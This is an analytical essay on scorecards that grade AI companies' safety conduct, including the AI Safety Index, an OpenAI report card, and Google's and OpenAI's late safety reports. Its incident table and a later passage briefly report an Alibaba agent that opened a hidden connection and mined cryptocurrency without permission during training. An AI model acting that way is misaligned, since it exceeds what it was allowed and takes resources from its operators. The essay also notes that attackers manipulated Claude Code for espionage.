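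When Stein-Perlman launched a rebuilt version of the site, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, "I don't feel great about the numbers." He saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked why, in that case, it had so many numbers. He answered that the scores conveyed a lot of real information, that they were much better than any existing substitute, and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. One of the site's designers added that they helped readers find the categories where companies differed most.

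Another reader called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% meant. In the White House study, 37% means 11 indicators out of 30, and anyone can look up which ones. A percentage that rests on one person's judgement of what matters has no such definition, although it can still reasonably summarise that judgement. I would trust AI Lab Watch's numbers to show a large gap between two companies, but not to measure how safe either one is.

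Scoring actions does not solve the problem of untriggered commitments. Readers of the site's first version, in 2024, objected that it marked companies down for lacking safeguards that their current models might not need. Stein-Perlman agreed that, strictly, a company should also earn the points if it showed it was ready to add the safeguard at a sensible threshold. But the scorecard would then give credit for promises as well as actions. One reader wanted an exception for security, where hardly any claim of readiness would be convincing.

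### The OpenAI Report Card: one company and one agreement

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, grades one company against the law and a signed agreement. A year earlier, OpenAI had turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of its original nonprofit. California Attorney General Bonta, whose office supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object in return for the undertakings listed in his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). He said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that these concessions would ensure that safety came first.

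The Report Card's publisher is almost certainly EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups. The Report Card quotes a May 2026 letter to California Attorney General Bonta as its publisher's own, and the quoted words about OpenAI's board nearly match EyesOnOpenAI's press release about the letter it sent him that month. The coalition wants an independent charity to control the nonprofit's assets, and its letter asked Bonta to revisit the deal. Russell, in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*, calls it a coalition of AI-skeptical groups. The Report Card's introduction says it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. Its facts may still be right, but it is best read as one side's case against OpenAI.

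Its verdict on control of the company is that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". The agreement required that, within a year, at least one "current" nonprofit director besides the chair of the safety committee serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Two of the nonprofit's eleven directors now serve only on its board, and the other nine also sit on the company's.

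Even the first half of the verdict is debatable. If "current" means serving when the parties signed, a newcomer doesn't count, and one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. If it means serving at the deadline, Christiano's appointment is enough. The Report Card paraphrases the clause as a duty to add a director, which doesn't address this ambiguity.

The second half of the verdict is harder to support, because it works better as a criticism of the deal than of OpenAI's compliance with it. EyesOnOpenAI objects that most directors still owe duties to both the mission and the investors. But Bonta accepted a board with as few as two directors free of that conflict, and the agreement requires annual training for those who serve on both boards.

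If the intent was real oversight, the number of separate directors is only a start, and the evidence on how they have used their power is mixed. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, also put Christiano on its safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board, though the clause required neither. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), another group that monitors the agreement, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. The same group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It also listed the missing second director as a warning sign, but Christiano's appointment filled that gap shortly afterward.

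The Report Card concludes that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and "has dismantled safety teams since". Its summary counts four teams dissolved since the restructuring, but its longer explanation says they were dissolved over roughly two years, and the restructuring was only one year old. The agreement also doesn't forbid OpenAI from closing a safety team. EyesOnOpenAI can use court records and press reports, which Wang and colleagues excluded, so it can find failures that OpenAI would not have publicized. But without the same search for other companies, readers can't tell whether a rival would have done better.

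A signed agreement is easier to grade than the White House commitments only where its terms are specific, such as those that can be checked by counting directors. OpenAI's undertaking to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens" is about as vague as the promise to protect children. Another clause requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, but outsiders cannot see what they considered. The agreement does require the company to publish an annual progress report, much as Wang and colleagues recommended. Not For Private Gain calls for that report to include when the safety committee used its powers, what staff and money it had, and how it learned of incidents. With those details, outsiders could check the company's account against court testimony and other records.

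## The AI Safety Index: policy and conduct in one grade

In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gives AI companies a single letter grade covering both what they promise and what they do. The Summer 2026 edition is the fourth since 2024. Wang and colleagues accepted evidence only from the companies themselves. The institute also uses court filings, press reports and outside tests, so a company can lose marks for something it did not publish.

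### From evidence to a letter

The edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, which the institute groups into six domains. For each indicator, institute staff compiled a sheet of facts about every company, using public sources and a survey that five companies answered. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts on AI research and governance then read the sheets. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company one letter grade per domain.

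Reviewers grade each domain as a whole, and the institute sets no weights for the indicators within it, so one reviewer might base a grade mostly on test results and another mostly on lawsuits. The institute converts the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and a plus or minus is worth about 0.3) and averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score. It then averages the six domain scores, so each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score whether it has four indicators or ten.

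| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
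| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letters in this table are rounded down. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points, and xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05. Elsewhere the institute gives OpenAI a C+, which its 2.28 would earn only if rounded to the nearest grade. The numbers are a better guide than the letters, but they are also imprecise. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, and even if all seven reviewers graded a domain, one of them could reverse that order by moving one company's grade two steps.

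Leaving the weights to the reviewers lets an expert treat a child-safety scandal as more important than a missing watermark, but it also means readers cannot tell what produced a grade. On Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, which tests whether models resist harmful requests, Alibaba's model scored 0.98, OpenAI's 0.97 and Anthropic's 0.96. Their grades for Current Harms, the domain that includes this test, were C-, C and B- respectively. Other evidence must have mattered more, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential and quotes only parts of the reviewers' comments. Missing data makes the grades even harder to interpret. The institute had no results for Meta's flagship model on any of the domain's four sets of benchmarks, so Meta's D- is based on the other five indicators.

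### What each domain grades

Risk Assessment comes closest to grading conduct alone. Its sheets cover the tests companies ran on their flagship models, and the institute asks reviewers to consider "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". Reviewers look at whether a company tested for dangerous capabilities, gave outsiders access before release and paid people who found flaws. They found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Such a trial measures how much an AI system improves people's ability to cause harm.

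Reviewers still depend on companies to describe their tests. OpenAI told the institute that its own staff were already using the model widely before outside testers finished their work. Reviewers criticised this, and the institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use begins. Google DeepMind did not say when its outside tests took place, and received no such recommendation. The institute ranks OpenAI first in the domain, so its openness did it little visible harm.

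Safety Frameworks grades documents. The institute borrowed the domain's four indicators from SaferAI, though its own reviewers decide the grades.

Current Harms is meant to grade outcomes. Besides the benchmarks, it covers watermarks, user privacy, safety incidents, military use, and protection against fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove a model's safeguards. Some of these topics are closer to policy than to outcomes. The privacy sheet, for example, mostly records whether a company's terms let it train models on users' conversations by default. The benchmarks measure how a model responds to test questions, which is only indirect evidence of harm in the world.

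The other three domains mix policy and conduct. In Existential Safety, reviewers look at companies' plans for controlling AI systems more capable than people and at their published safety research. They found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy, but ranked them above the rest for their research and their support for outside researchers. The institute counted 46 relevant publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI and none from xAI. Governance combines a company's legal structure with its treatment of whistleblowers, and Information Sharing combines published documents, pledges and lobbying.

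The overall average can hide differences between a company's grades for Safety Frameworks and Current Harms. Meta earned a C- for frameworks and a D- for harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each earned a D- for frameworks and a C- for harms. These gaps cancel out when the institute averages the domains, but they would matter to anyone who wanted to give conduct more weight.

### Credit for signing

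DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no safety framework of their own, but reviewers raised their Safety Frameworks scores slightly because each had signed a general set of safety commitments. One reviewer dismissed these commitments as generic. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also received credit for their dedicated safety teams. Both received a D-, one step below xAI, which has a framework.

Mistral's credit for signing the Seoul commitments is the hardest to justify. The commitments required it to publish a framework by early 2025, and it still has not done so, breaking the term that is easiest to check. The credit was too small to lift Mistral above an F, but awarding it was wrong in principle. A signature is some evidence of intent before the first deadline, but once that deadline passes, a grader can check whether the company kept its promise and should score that instead.

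Signatures also count towards the Information Sharing grade. Four of its ten indicators record whether a company has joined a voluntary scheme, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or answered the institute's own survey. Another covers whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Among the nine companies, only Z.ai's chief executive had signed the statement, but Z.ai has continued to build advanced models and has published no framework for managing their risks.

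The institute's indicator on the Seoul commitments records whether a company has published a framework and how far the company has implemented it, though the institute says it measures adherence. Anthropic's entry cites the company's survey answer that it had fully implemented most of its safeguards. Meta's entry uses the same wording, while the entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe implementation as still in progress. No outsider confirmed any of this, so a company with a stricter idea of "implemented" would look worse than a rival that had done the same work.

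### Whistleblowing: the policy and the track record

Employees are often the only people who can see whether a company is following its safety framework, so it matters whether they can report problems without losing their jobs. The Index has separate indicators for a company's policy on such reporting and its conduct, which are useful for checking how closely the two agree.

Institute staff assess policy quality by scoring 29 features of a company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10. They group the features into five areas, such as reporting channels and protection from retaliation, and average the area scores. Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. No other company scored above 1.0. Google and Meta keep their full policies private, so their scores rely partly on what they told the institute.

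The track record indicator covers what happened to people who spoke up and how companies used agreements that restrict what former staff may say. Reviewers found that the record did not match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, and considered the mismatch sharpest at Meta. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir, and Meta began emergency arbitration, claiming she had broken a non-disparagement agreement. The resulting order bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

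One item in Meta's policy score had pointed to this problem. Staff gave Meta 10 out of 10 for listing prohibited forms of retaliation but 0 for explicitly stating that non-disparagement agreements cannot stop someone from reporting a safety concern. Anthropic and Google each scored 9 on that item. The weakness was visible in the policy but not in the average, because full marks on the item would have raised Meta's overall policy score only from 4.7 to 5.0. The memoir was not a report about AI safety, though, so the case shows how Meta treats a critic rather than how it would treat an engineer who reported a dangerous model.

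The four leading policy scores are within one point of each other, while the Governance grades range from Anthropic's B to Meta's D+. Track records probably explain some of that spread. The domain also covers company structure, and the institute does not publish separate grades for track record and structure.

The conduct evidence also has problems, because it includes disputed and failed claims. OpenAI fired an executive in January 2026 after she had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company cited sexual discrimination as its reason, and the institute's sheet does not establish which account is right. Google's entry includes a sales employee who alleged retaliation after reporting her manager. The institute notes that a tribunal judge dismissed all three of her claims, but it still includes the case in Google's record. It advises reviewers to give evidence from the past two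 years twice the weight of older evidence, but has no similar rule for separating proven retaliation from a claim that failed.

The institute found no reported whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Reviewers disagreed about how to interpret this. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether staff have nothing to report or are afraid to report it.

### How well established are the incidents?

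The Summer 2026 edition added an indicator called Major Safety Incidents & Response. It covers publicly reported incidents in which a company's AI products caused serious harm or could have, and how the company responded. The institute describes it as a reality check on companies' public safety claims.

Incidents had already affected grades before this indicator existed. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the previous edition, attributed a considerable fall in Current Harms scores partly to incidents involving ChatGPT. The new indicator at least puts the evidence for each company in one place. If a reviewer weighted the nine indicators in Current Harms equally, incidents would make up less than 2% of a company's overall grade. Reviewers evidently gave them more weight, since the institute reports that real harms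 lowered the scores of companies with good benchmark results.

The entries differ greatly in how firmly anyone has established them:

| Incident | Company graded | Firmest evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to children on Meta's platforms | Meta | A jury verdict and $375 million in penalties | Whether the verdict had anything to do with AI chatbots |
| Hackers' use of Claude Code against about thirty targets | Anthropic | Anthropic's own investigation | Who the attackers were and how much the AI did by itself |
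| An AI agent that mined cryptocurrency without permission during training | Alibaba Cloud | A research paper by the agent's developers | Whether outsiders would confirm the account |
| A database that exposed over a million records, including users' chats | DeepSeek | Outside security researchers, who found it | Whether anyone else had found it first |
| The suicide of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user | OpenAI | A lawsuit by his parents | Whether ChatGPT contributed and whether OpenAI is liable |
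| Deaths and self-harm linked to Character.AI's chatbots | Google DeepMind | Lawsuits that ended in settlements | Whether Google shares responsibility for another company's product |
| A strike on a school in Minab, Iran | Anthropic | Press reports | Whether Claude had any part in selecting the target |

The table's entry on Meta cites a jury verdict, the strongest kind of evidence in the table, but the verdict may not establish the conduct the entry describes. The institute lists the case under minors' access to romantic and sexual chatbots. New Mexico's attorney general had alleged that Mark Zuckerberg personally approved that access, and Meta replied that the state was quoting documents selectively. Before the trial, Meta asked the judge to exclude any mention of AI chatbots, and the institute does not record how the judge ruled. The jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the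 safety of its platforms and endangered children. Those findings are serious whether or not the jury heard about chatbots, but a reader could easily take the $375 million as a penalty for Meta's AI.

The two company disclosures are credible about the basic facts, since neither company had an obvious reason to invent an embarrassing event, but they are weaker on the details. Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state and said that the AI had worked without much human help. Critics objected that its report lacked the technical information needed to check this. Disclosure can also earn a company credit. Reviewers thought that Alibaba had responded properly after its agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processing power to cryptocurrency mining.

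A lawsuit contains allegations, and a settlement doesn't show that they were true. Some of the cases against OpenAI cite the company's own documents, which puts more evidence behind them than a bare claim has. The parents in the suicide case argue that OpenAI's published rules for its models show a deliberate decision to remove safety protocols. A court could accept that the rules changed and still reject the parents' explanation of why, or find that the change had no effect on their son.

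The Minab entry describes the most serious harm and has the weakest evidence. According to the press reports the institute cites, the strike killed at least 175 people, mostly young girls, and Claude may have been involved through a military targeting system. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied Claude's involvement, and the US military was still investigating when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know how the system had been used. The strike also appears in the sheet on military use, so reviewers saw it twice in one domain. The military sheet includes a warning that its evidence varies in strength and that companies dispute some of it, but the incidents sheet has no such warning, although it needs one just as much.

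Waiting for a verdict in every case would be a poor solution, because courts take years and a company may have replaced the model several times by then. A grader could instead give full weight to conduct that the company does not dispute and provisional weight to the rest. For example, in 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier without alerting the police, and it failed to detect a second account that the attacker then opened. OpenAI at first defended its decision, but Sam Altman later apologised and promised to refer such cases to the police more readily. A grader does not need a court to establish these events, although a reported claim that OpenAI rejected its own staff's recommendation to notify the police is less certain.

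Even the sheet's account of how companies respond has errors. Alibaba Cloud's entry lists emergency drills and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, and cites the company's survey response, but Alibaba Cloud did not submit one. The answer may belong to Z.ai, which did reply and which the institute praises elsewhere for its incident response. If so, reviewers gave some credit to the wrong company.

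### Misuse, partners and the number of users

An incident can involve a company's product without showing much about how careful the company was. In the espionage case, attackers manipulated Claude in violation of Anthropic's rules. If Claude played a part at Minab, it was one component of a system that Palantir had helped build and the US military operated. Character.AI is a separate company from Google, although the plaintiffs called Google a co-creator of its chatbot because Google had supplied money, staff and technology. Mistral's only entry is about hackers who stole its source code, which is evidence about its security but not about how its models behave.

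The institute puts all of these on one list and leaves reviewers to decide how much responsibility each company bears. A more useful sheet would separate harm that a model caused unprompted, harm that a user sought, and harm that arose through a partner or customer. A developer can still be at fault when someone else misuses its product, particularly if the misuse was foreseeable and the safeguards were weak. In such cases, what the developer knew and how quickly it acted are better evidence of its conduct than the harm alone.

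The indicator also does not adjust for the number of users. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, has 5 million users and one serious incident a year for every 10 million. It would average one incident every two years and have none in most years. A rival with 500 million users and a fifth of Larkfield's incident rate per user would average ten incidents a year. Anyone comparing the two lists would conclude that the rival was far more dangerous, although each of its users would face a fifth of the risk.

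The grading scale makes this mistake more likely. For Current Harms, a C means "occasional moderate failures" and a D means "frequent safety failures", but the institute does not specify whether "frequent" means per year, per user or per conversation. OpenAI's entry is the longest in the sheet and includes several deaths and two mass shootings, but some of that length must reflect how many people use ChatGPT.

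Dividing harm by the number of users would give an incomplete measure. The public has reason to care about the total harm a company causes, and a company with an enormous audience has a duty to plan for rare events. Reliable user numbers may also be hard to get, and people use some products far more intensively than others. A sensible sheet would give both the total and, where possible, the rate. It would also note repeated failures of the same kind, because a second failure after a clear warning is evidence of carelessness at a company of any size.

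Some companies' conduct is also easier to observe than others'. Most of the lawsuits in the sheet come from American courts, where filings become public and journalists report on them. The institute found no comparable cases against Z.ai or DeepSeek. That could mean their products caused less harm, fewer people used them in risky ways, or the harm was less likely to reach a court or a newspaper.

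### Rhetoric and "revealed behavior"

A main finding of the Summer 2026 edition is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". The Future of Life Institute names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and concludes that companies' stated commitments do not reliably indicate their safety practice.

Most of the evidence behind this finding is about politics. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has often warned of the dangers of AI, while an industry association that Google belongs to opposed an Illinois safety bill. Elon Musk told a jury in 2026 that AI could kill everyone, but xAI has taken no public position on most safety legislation. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, helped set up a political group that has raised more than $125 million and campaigns against what it considers burdensome regulation. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly.

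This is good evidence that executives' speeches do not predict what their companies lobby for. It is weaker evidence about stated commitments, because a company could oppose every safety bill and still keep every promise in its framework. The company might object to a law because of its cost, its wording or the prospect of different rules in every state. Reviewers also criticised the retreat from earlier promises to pause development, and that retreat is more direct evidence of whether commitments last.

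Some of the political evidence is also uncertain. Reviewers faulted OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, but the sheet they were given lists no public stance on that bill. It does describe a letter in which OpenAI urged the state's governor to align California's rules with federal and international ones, which reviewers could fairly interpret as opposition.

The previous edition, published in December 2025, had a similar message. Its headline was that safety practices fell short of public commitments, but in the text Cumming reports that practices fell far short of emerging global standards *despite* companies' commitments, mainly because implementation was uneven. A company that promised less than a global standard requires can miss the standard without breaking a promise. The finding therefore supports the complaint that companies do too little, but only partly supports the complaint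 that they don't keep their word.

### What reviewers must take on trust

The institute says it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does little or just publishes little about what it does. It leaves out investment in protecting model weights from theft because companies rarely disclose it, and it concedes that safety culture is hard to measure. It expects its figures to understate current harm, since benchmarks miss effects such as psychosis associated with chatbot use or damage to education.

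These limits matter most for conduct evidence. A false claim about testing would raise a company's Risk Assessment grade until somebody exposed it. The institute could then use the exposure as evidence, which is the main advantage of its method over one that relies on company documents alone.

The choice of reviewers matters more than usual because they set their own weights. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates who share that concern. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest and acknowledges that their backgrounds shape their judgments. A panel that worries about catastrophe will probably grade every company severely, which lowers the grades more than it changes the companies' ranking. A panel that gave less weight to military work,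 or more to the benefits of releasing models openly, could also change the ranking.

Mistral, which came last, objects on the second ground. It told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and equip with their own safeguards. The objection has some merit. Testing a bare model may understate the safety of the finished product, and a developer cannot easily stop customers from fine-tuning a model that they run themselves. But Z.ai also releases the weights of its leading models, and its model scored 0.94 on AIR-Bench, compared with 0.40 for Mistral's. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that regulations or company policies would prohibit. Releasing a model's weights also does not prevent a company from publishing the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

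## Gemini 2.5 Pro: what a late safety document proves

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model, without a safety document. Anyone can quickly check whether a company has published such a document, while some of the incidents in the AI Safety Index may take courts years to settle. The dates are hardly in dispute, but Google and its critics still disagree about whether the company broke a promise.

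### From the March release to the April results

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It called the release experimental, but TIME reported that within days Google had extended access to all of Gemini's hundreds of millions of free users. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

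Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. The card listed tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework but gave no results for them. Google published the results on 28 April in a 17-page update, and a longer technical report in late June.

In its April results, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. The public had reason to know this, but people had been using the model for 34 days before they could read about it. Google's framework sets alert thresholds as an early warning, below the critical capability levels at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels. In one set of hacking challenges, the model solved 10 of 13 at medium difficulty and 1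 of 13 hard ones. Google planned to test more often and work faster on safeguards in response.

### What Google had promised

Google had signed three sets of commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits companies to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", meaning models more powerful than the industry frontier. The reports should cover tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as a company can responsibly disclose them. A G7 code of conduct from October 2023 has a similar clause on capabilities and limitations. The Seoul text, which the UK government published in 2024, repeats the promise to report publicly. It also commits companies to assess risks before deploying a model and to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments take part in assessing those risks.

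None of the three gives a deadline for the report, so Google could publish three weeks after release and still satisfy the wording. The critics have a better argument from the purpose of the promise. According to the White House text, users should understand the known capabilities and limits of the systems they use, and people using Gemini in early April could not. If no deadline were implied, a company could publish its report on the day it retired the model and claim to have kept its promise. A grader therefore has to assume some reasonable limit, and fair-minded graders could disagree about whether 22 days exceeds it.

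The promise about outsiders is easier to apply. Because it includes the words "if at all", a company can answer that no outsider took part, but it can't refuse to answer. When Fortune asked in April whether British or American government testers had examined the model, Google did not say. The update of 28 April mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google told TIME only in August, 157 days after the release, that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and with a group of outside experts that included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google could reply that the clause asks for a description of its process rather than a list of names for each model. Even so, the complaint about outside testers is stronger than the better-known one about the missing card.

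### The "experimental" defence and the parliamentarians' letter

Google first defended itself on 3 April, when Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was experimental. She said Google releases such versions in a limited way, collects feedback, and publishes a card when the model goes into production. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that a spokesperson later called any suggestion that Google had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

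The defence would be reasonable for a small trial, but Google released the model to every free user. The White House commitments apply to "public releases" and the Seoul ones to deployment, and neither text exempts experiments. OpenAI (2025) had published a system card for GPT-4.5 in February, even though it called the model a research preview. If a label could postpone the duty, each company could set its own deadline by choosing when to drop the label.

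On 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians, including the former Defence Secretary Des Browne, made much the same point in the activist group PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The signatories accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" and asked it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and give the dates of their work.

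Google answered that it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", the AI Security Institute. Google told TIME that it gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release, but readers could easily take its answer to mean that the institute had tested the model before then.

The letter is also inaccurate: it dates the first card to a month after the release and omits the results that Google published on 28 April. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background document for the letter, is more careful. It accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment, and alleges an explicit violation only over Google's silence about government testers.

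PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Other companies had done no better. TIME noted that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, and Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). The amount of criticism a company receives is therefore a poor guide to how badly it has behaved, and a grader would do better to run the same check on every major release by every company.

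### Were the tests missing, or only the results?

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two explanations for the sparse model card of 16 April. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have finished them and held back the results until the model's full release. The first would be much worse, because Google would have released the model without knowing how dangerous it was.

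Google's documents don't establish whether it ran its evaluations before the experimental release in March. In the April model card, Google said it had run them "prior to release", but that card describes the later Preview version, so "release" could mean either launch. In the 9 May edition, Google kept the description of the tests but removed the words about timing. Neither edition gives dates for the dangerous-capability tests.

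The May edition does describe how Google could have justified a release without them. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before its next regular round of tests will stay below the corresponding critical level. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 therefore made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. The forecast was right, though the new model came close enough to the critical level for cyberattacks to reach the alert threshold.

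A grader can therefore mark Google down for late publication but should record the timing of its internal tests as unknown. The government's test came after the release, because the institute received the model later than the public did. Sharing the model that late was poor practice, but it probably didn't break the Seoul commitments, under which companies agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

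Graders should also save a dated copy of each card. In April Google reported that the model broke its safety rules on image prompts 4.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In May, after revising its tests, it put the improvement for the same model at 0.8 points.

### Deep research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI released two products with similar gaps in early 2025. The first was deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, which OpenAI launched for Pro subscribers on 2 February. In a note added to *Introducing deep research* (2025) the next day, OpenAI said that it had tested the model, rated it a medium risk, and would publish a system card when it opened the tool to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. It did both on 25 February, 23 days after the launch. One commentary, *We're in Deep Research*, summed up OpenAI's position as the view that a limited release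 "doesn't really count", which is close to Google's argument about experiments.

OpenAI kept the promise it made on 3 February, but it had set that deadline itself, after the launch. The delay also held back important findings. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that the model was OpenAI's first to earn a medium rating for cybersecurity, and that several biology tests showed OpenAI's models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's framework allowed the release of models with a medium rating. OpenAI said it had completed its safety tests before the launch and used the weeks before the wider release for more human probing and automated testing.

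The second product was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI launched on 14 April. The programmer Simon Willison noted that it had already been available for two weeks under a code name on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models on 16 April, with a safety report.

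Scores that Google, a competitor, included in its May card give the reason some support. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with other models, using the scores their developers had published. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 scored 66.3%, below DeepSeek's R1 at 71.5% and the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.0%. The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so GPT-4.1 probably fell outside them.

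The White House commitments are less clear. They apply to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" and give GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. GPT-4.1 was out of scope if "current" means at the time of each release, but in scope if it means July 2023, when the companies signed, because OpenAI advertised it as a substantial improvement on GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. The word "frontier" supports the first reading, and the list of named models supports the second.

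OpenAI later filled part of the gap. When it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, it also introduced a public page of safety scores, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. The page, OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), covers forbidden content, jailbreaks, factual errors and whether a model prioritizes instructions correctly. It has no category for biological or cyber capabilities, which a frontier safety report would be expected to address.

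### Rushed launches and unnamed sources

A safety document published on time can also describe rushed work. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that evaluators had six months with GPT-4, and attributes the word "reckless" to a current tester. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the story relied on eight people familiar with the matter.

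Eight people's accounts are much better evidence than one person's, but the several outlets that repeated the story were relying on a single investigation. The accounts also don't show that OpenAI broke a particular promise. The Seoul commitments require a company to assess risks before deployment but set no minimum time, so a week of tests could comply. Some tests are automated and quick, and a modest update may need less work than GPT-4 did.

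Even so, testers with less time probably miss more. OpenAI acknowledged in the deep research card that its results were a lower bound on the model's abilities, because more prompting or further training might bring out others that its testers hadn't seen. A grader who ignored every unnamed source would lose almost all evidence of shortened testing, since employees who describe it often have good reason to stay anonymous.

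The grader should record the report as provisional evidence about the quality of testing and keep it off the list of lapses. The grader can then ask every company when tests on the final version of a model began and ended, and how long outsiders had access. All companies should get these questions because one whose staff never talk to journalists may be testing just as quickly. Any dates a company supplies can replace the anonymous account. If a company refuses, the grader can note the refusal but still won't know how long the tests took.

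### Six questions about a lapse

The disputes over these releases come down to six questions that a grader could ask about any alleged lapse.

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Deep research | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly did the company promise? | To report capabilities and limits, and explain outsiders' role; no deadline | The same, plus a card when Plus users got access | The same general promises |
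| Did the release fall under the promise? | Yes, despite the experimental label | Probably, despite the limited launch | Disputed |
| How long did the gap last? | 22 days for the card, 34 for dangerous-capability results, 157 for names of testers | 23 days | About a month for some scores; OpenAI planned no full report |
| Was the work undone or only unpublished? | Google says unpublished; test dates unknown | OpenAI says unpublished, with extra tests after launch | Unknown for dangerous capabilities |
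| Did the company repair it? | Mostly, by August | Yes | Partly |
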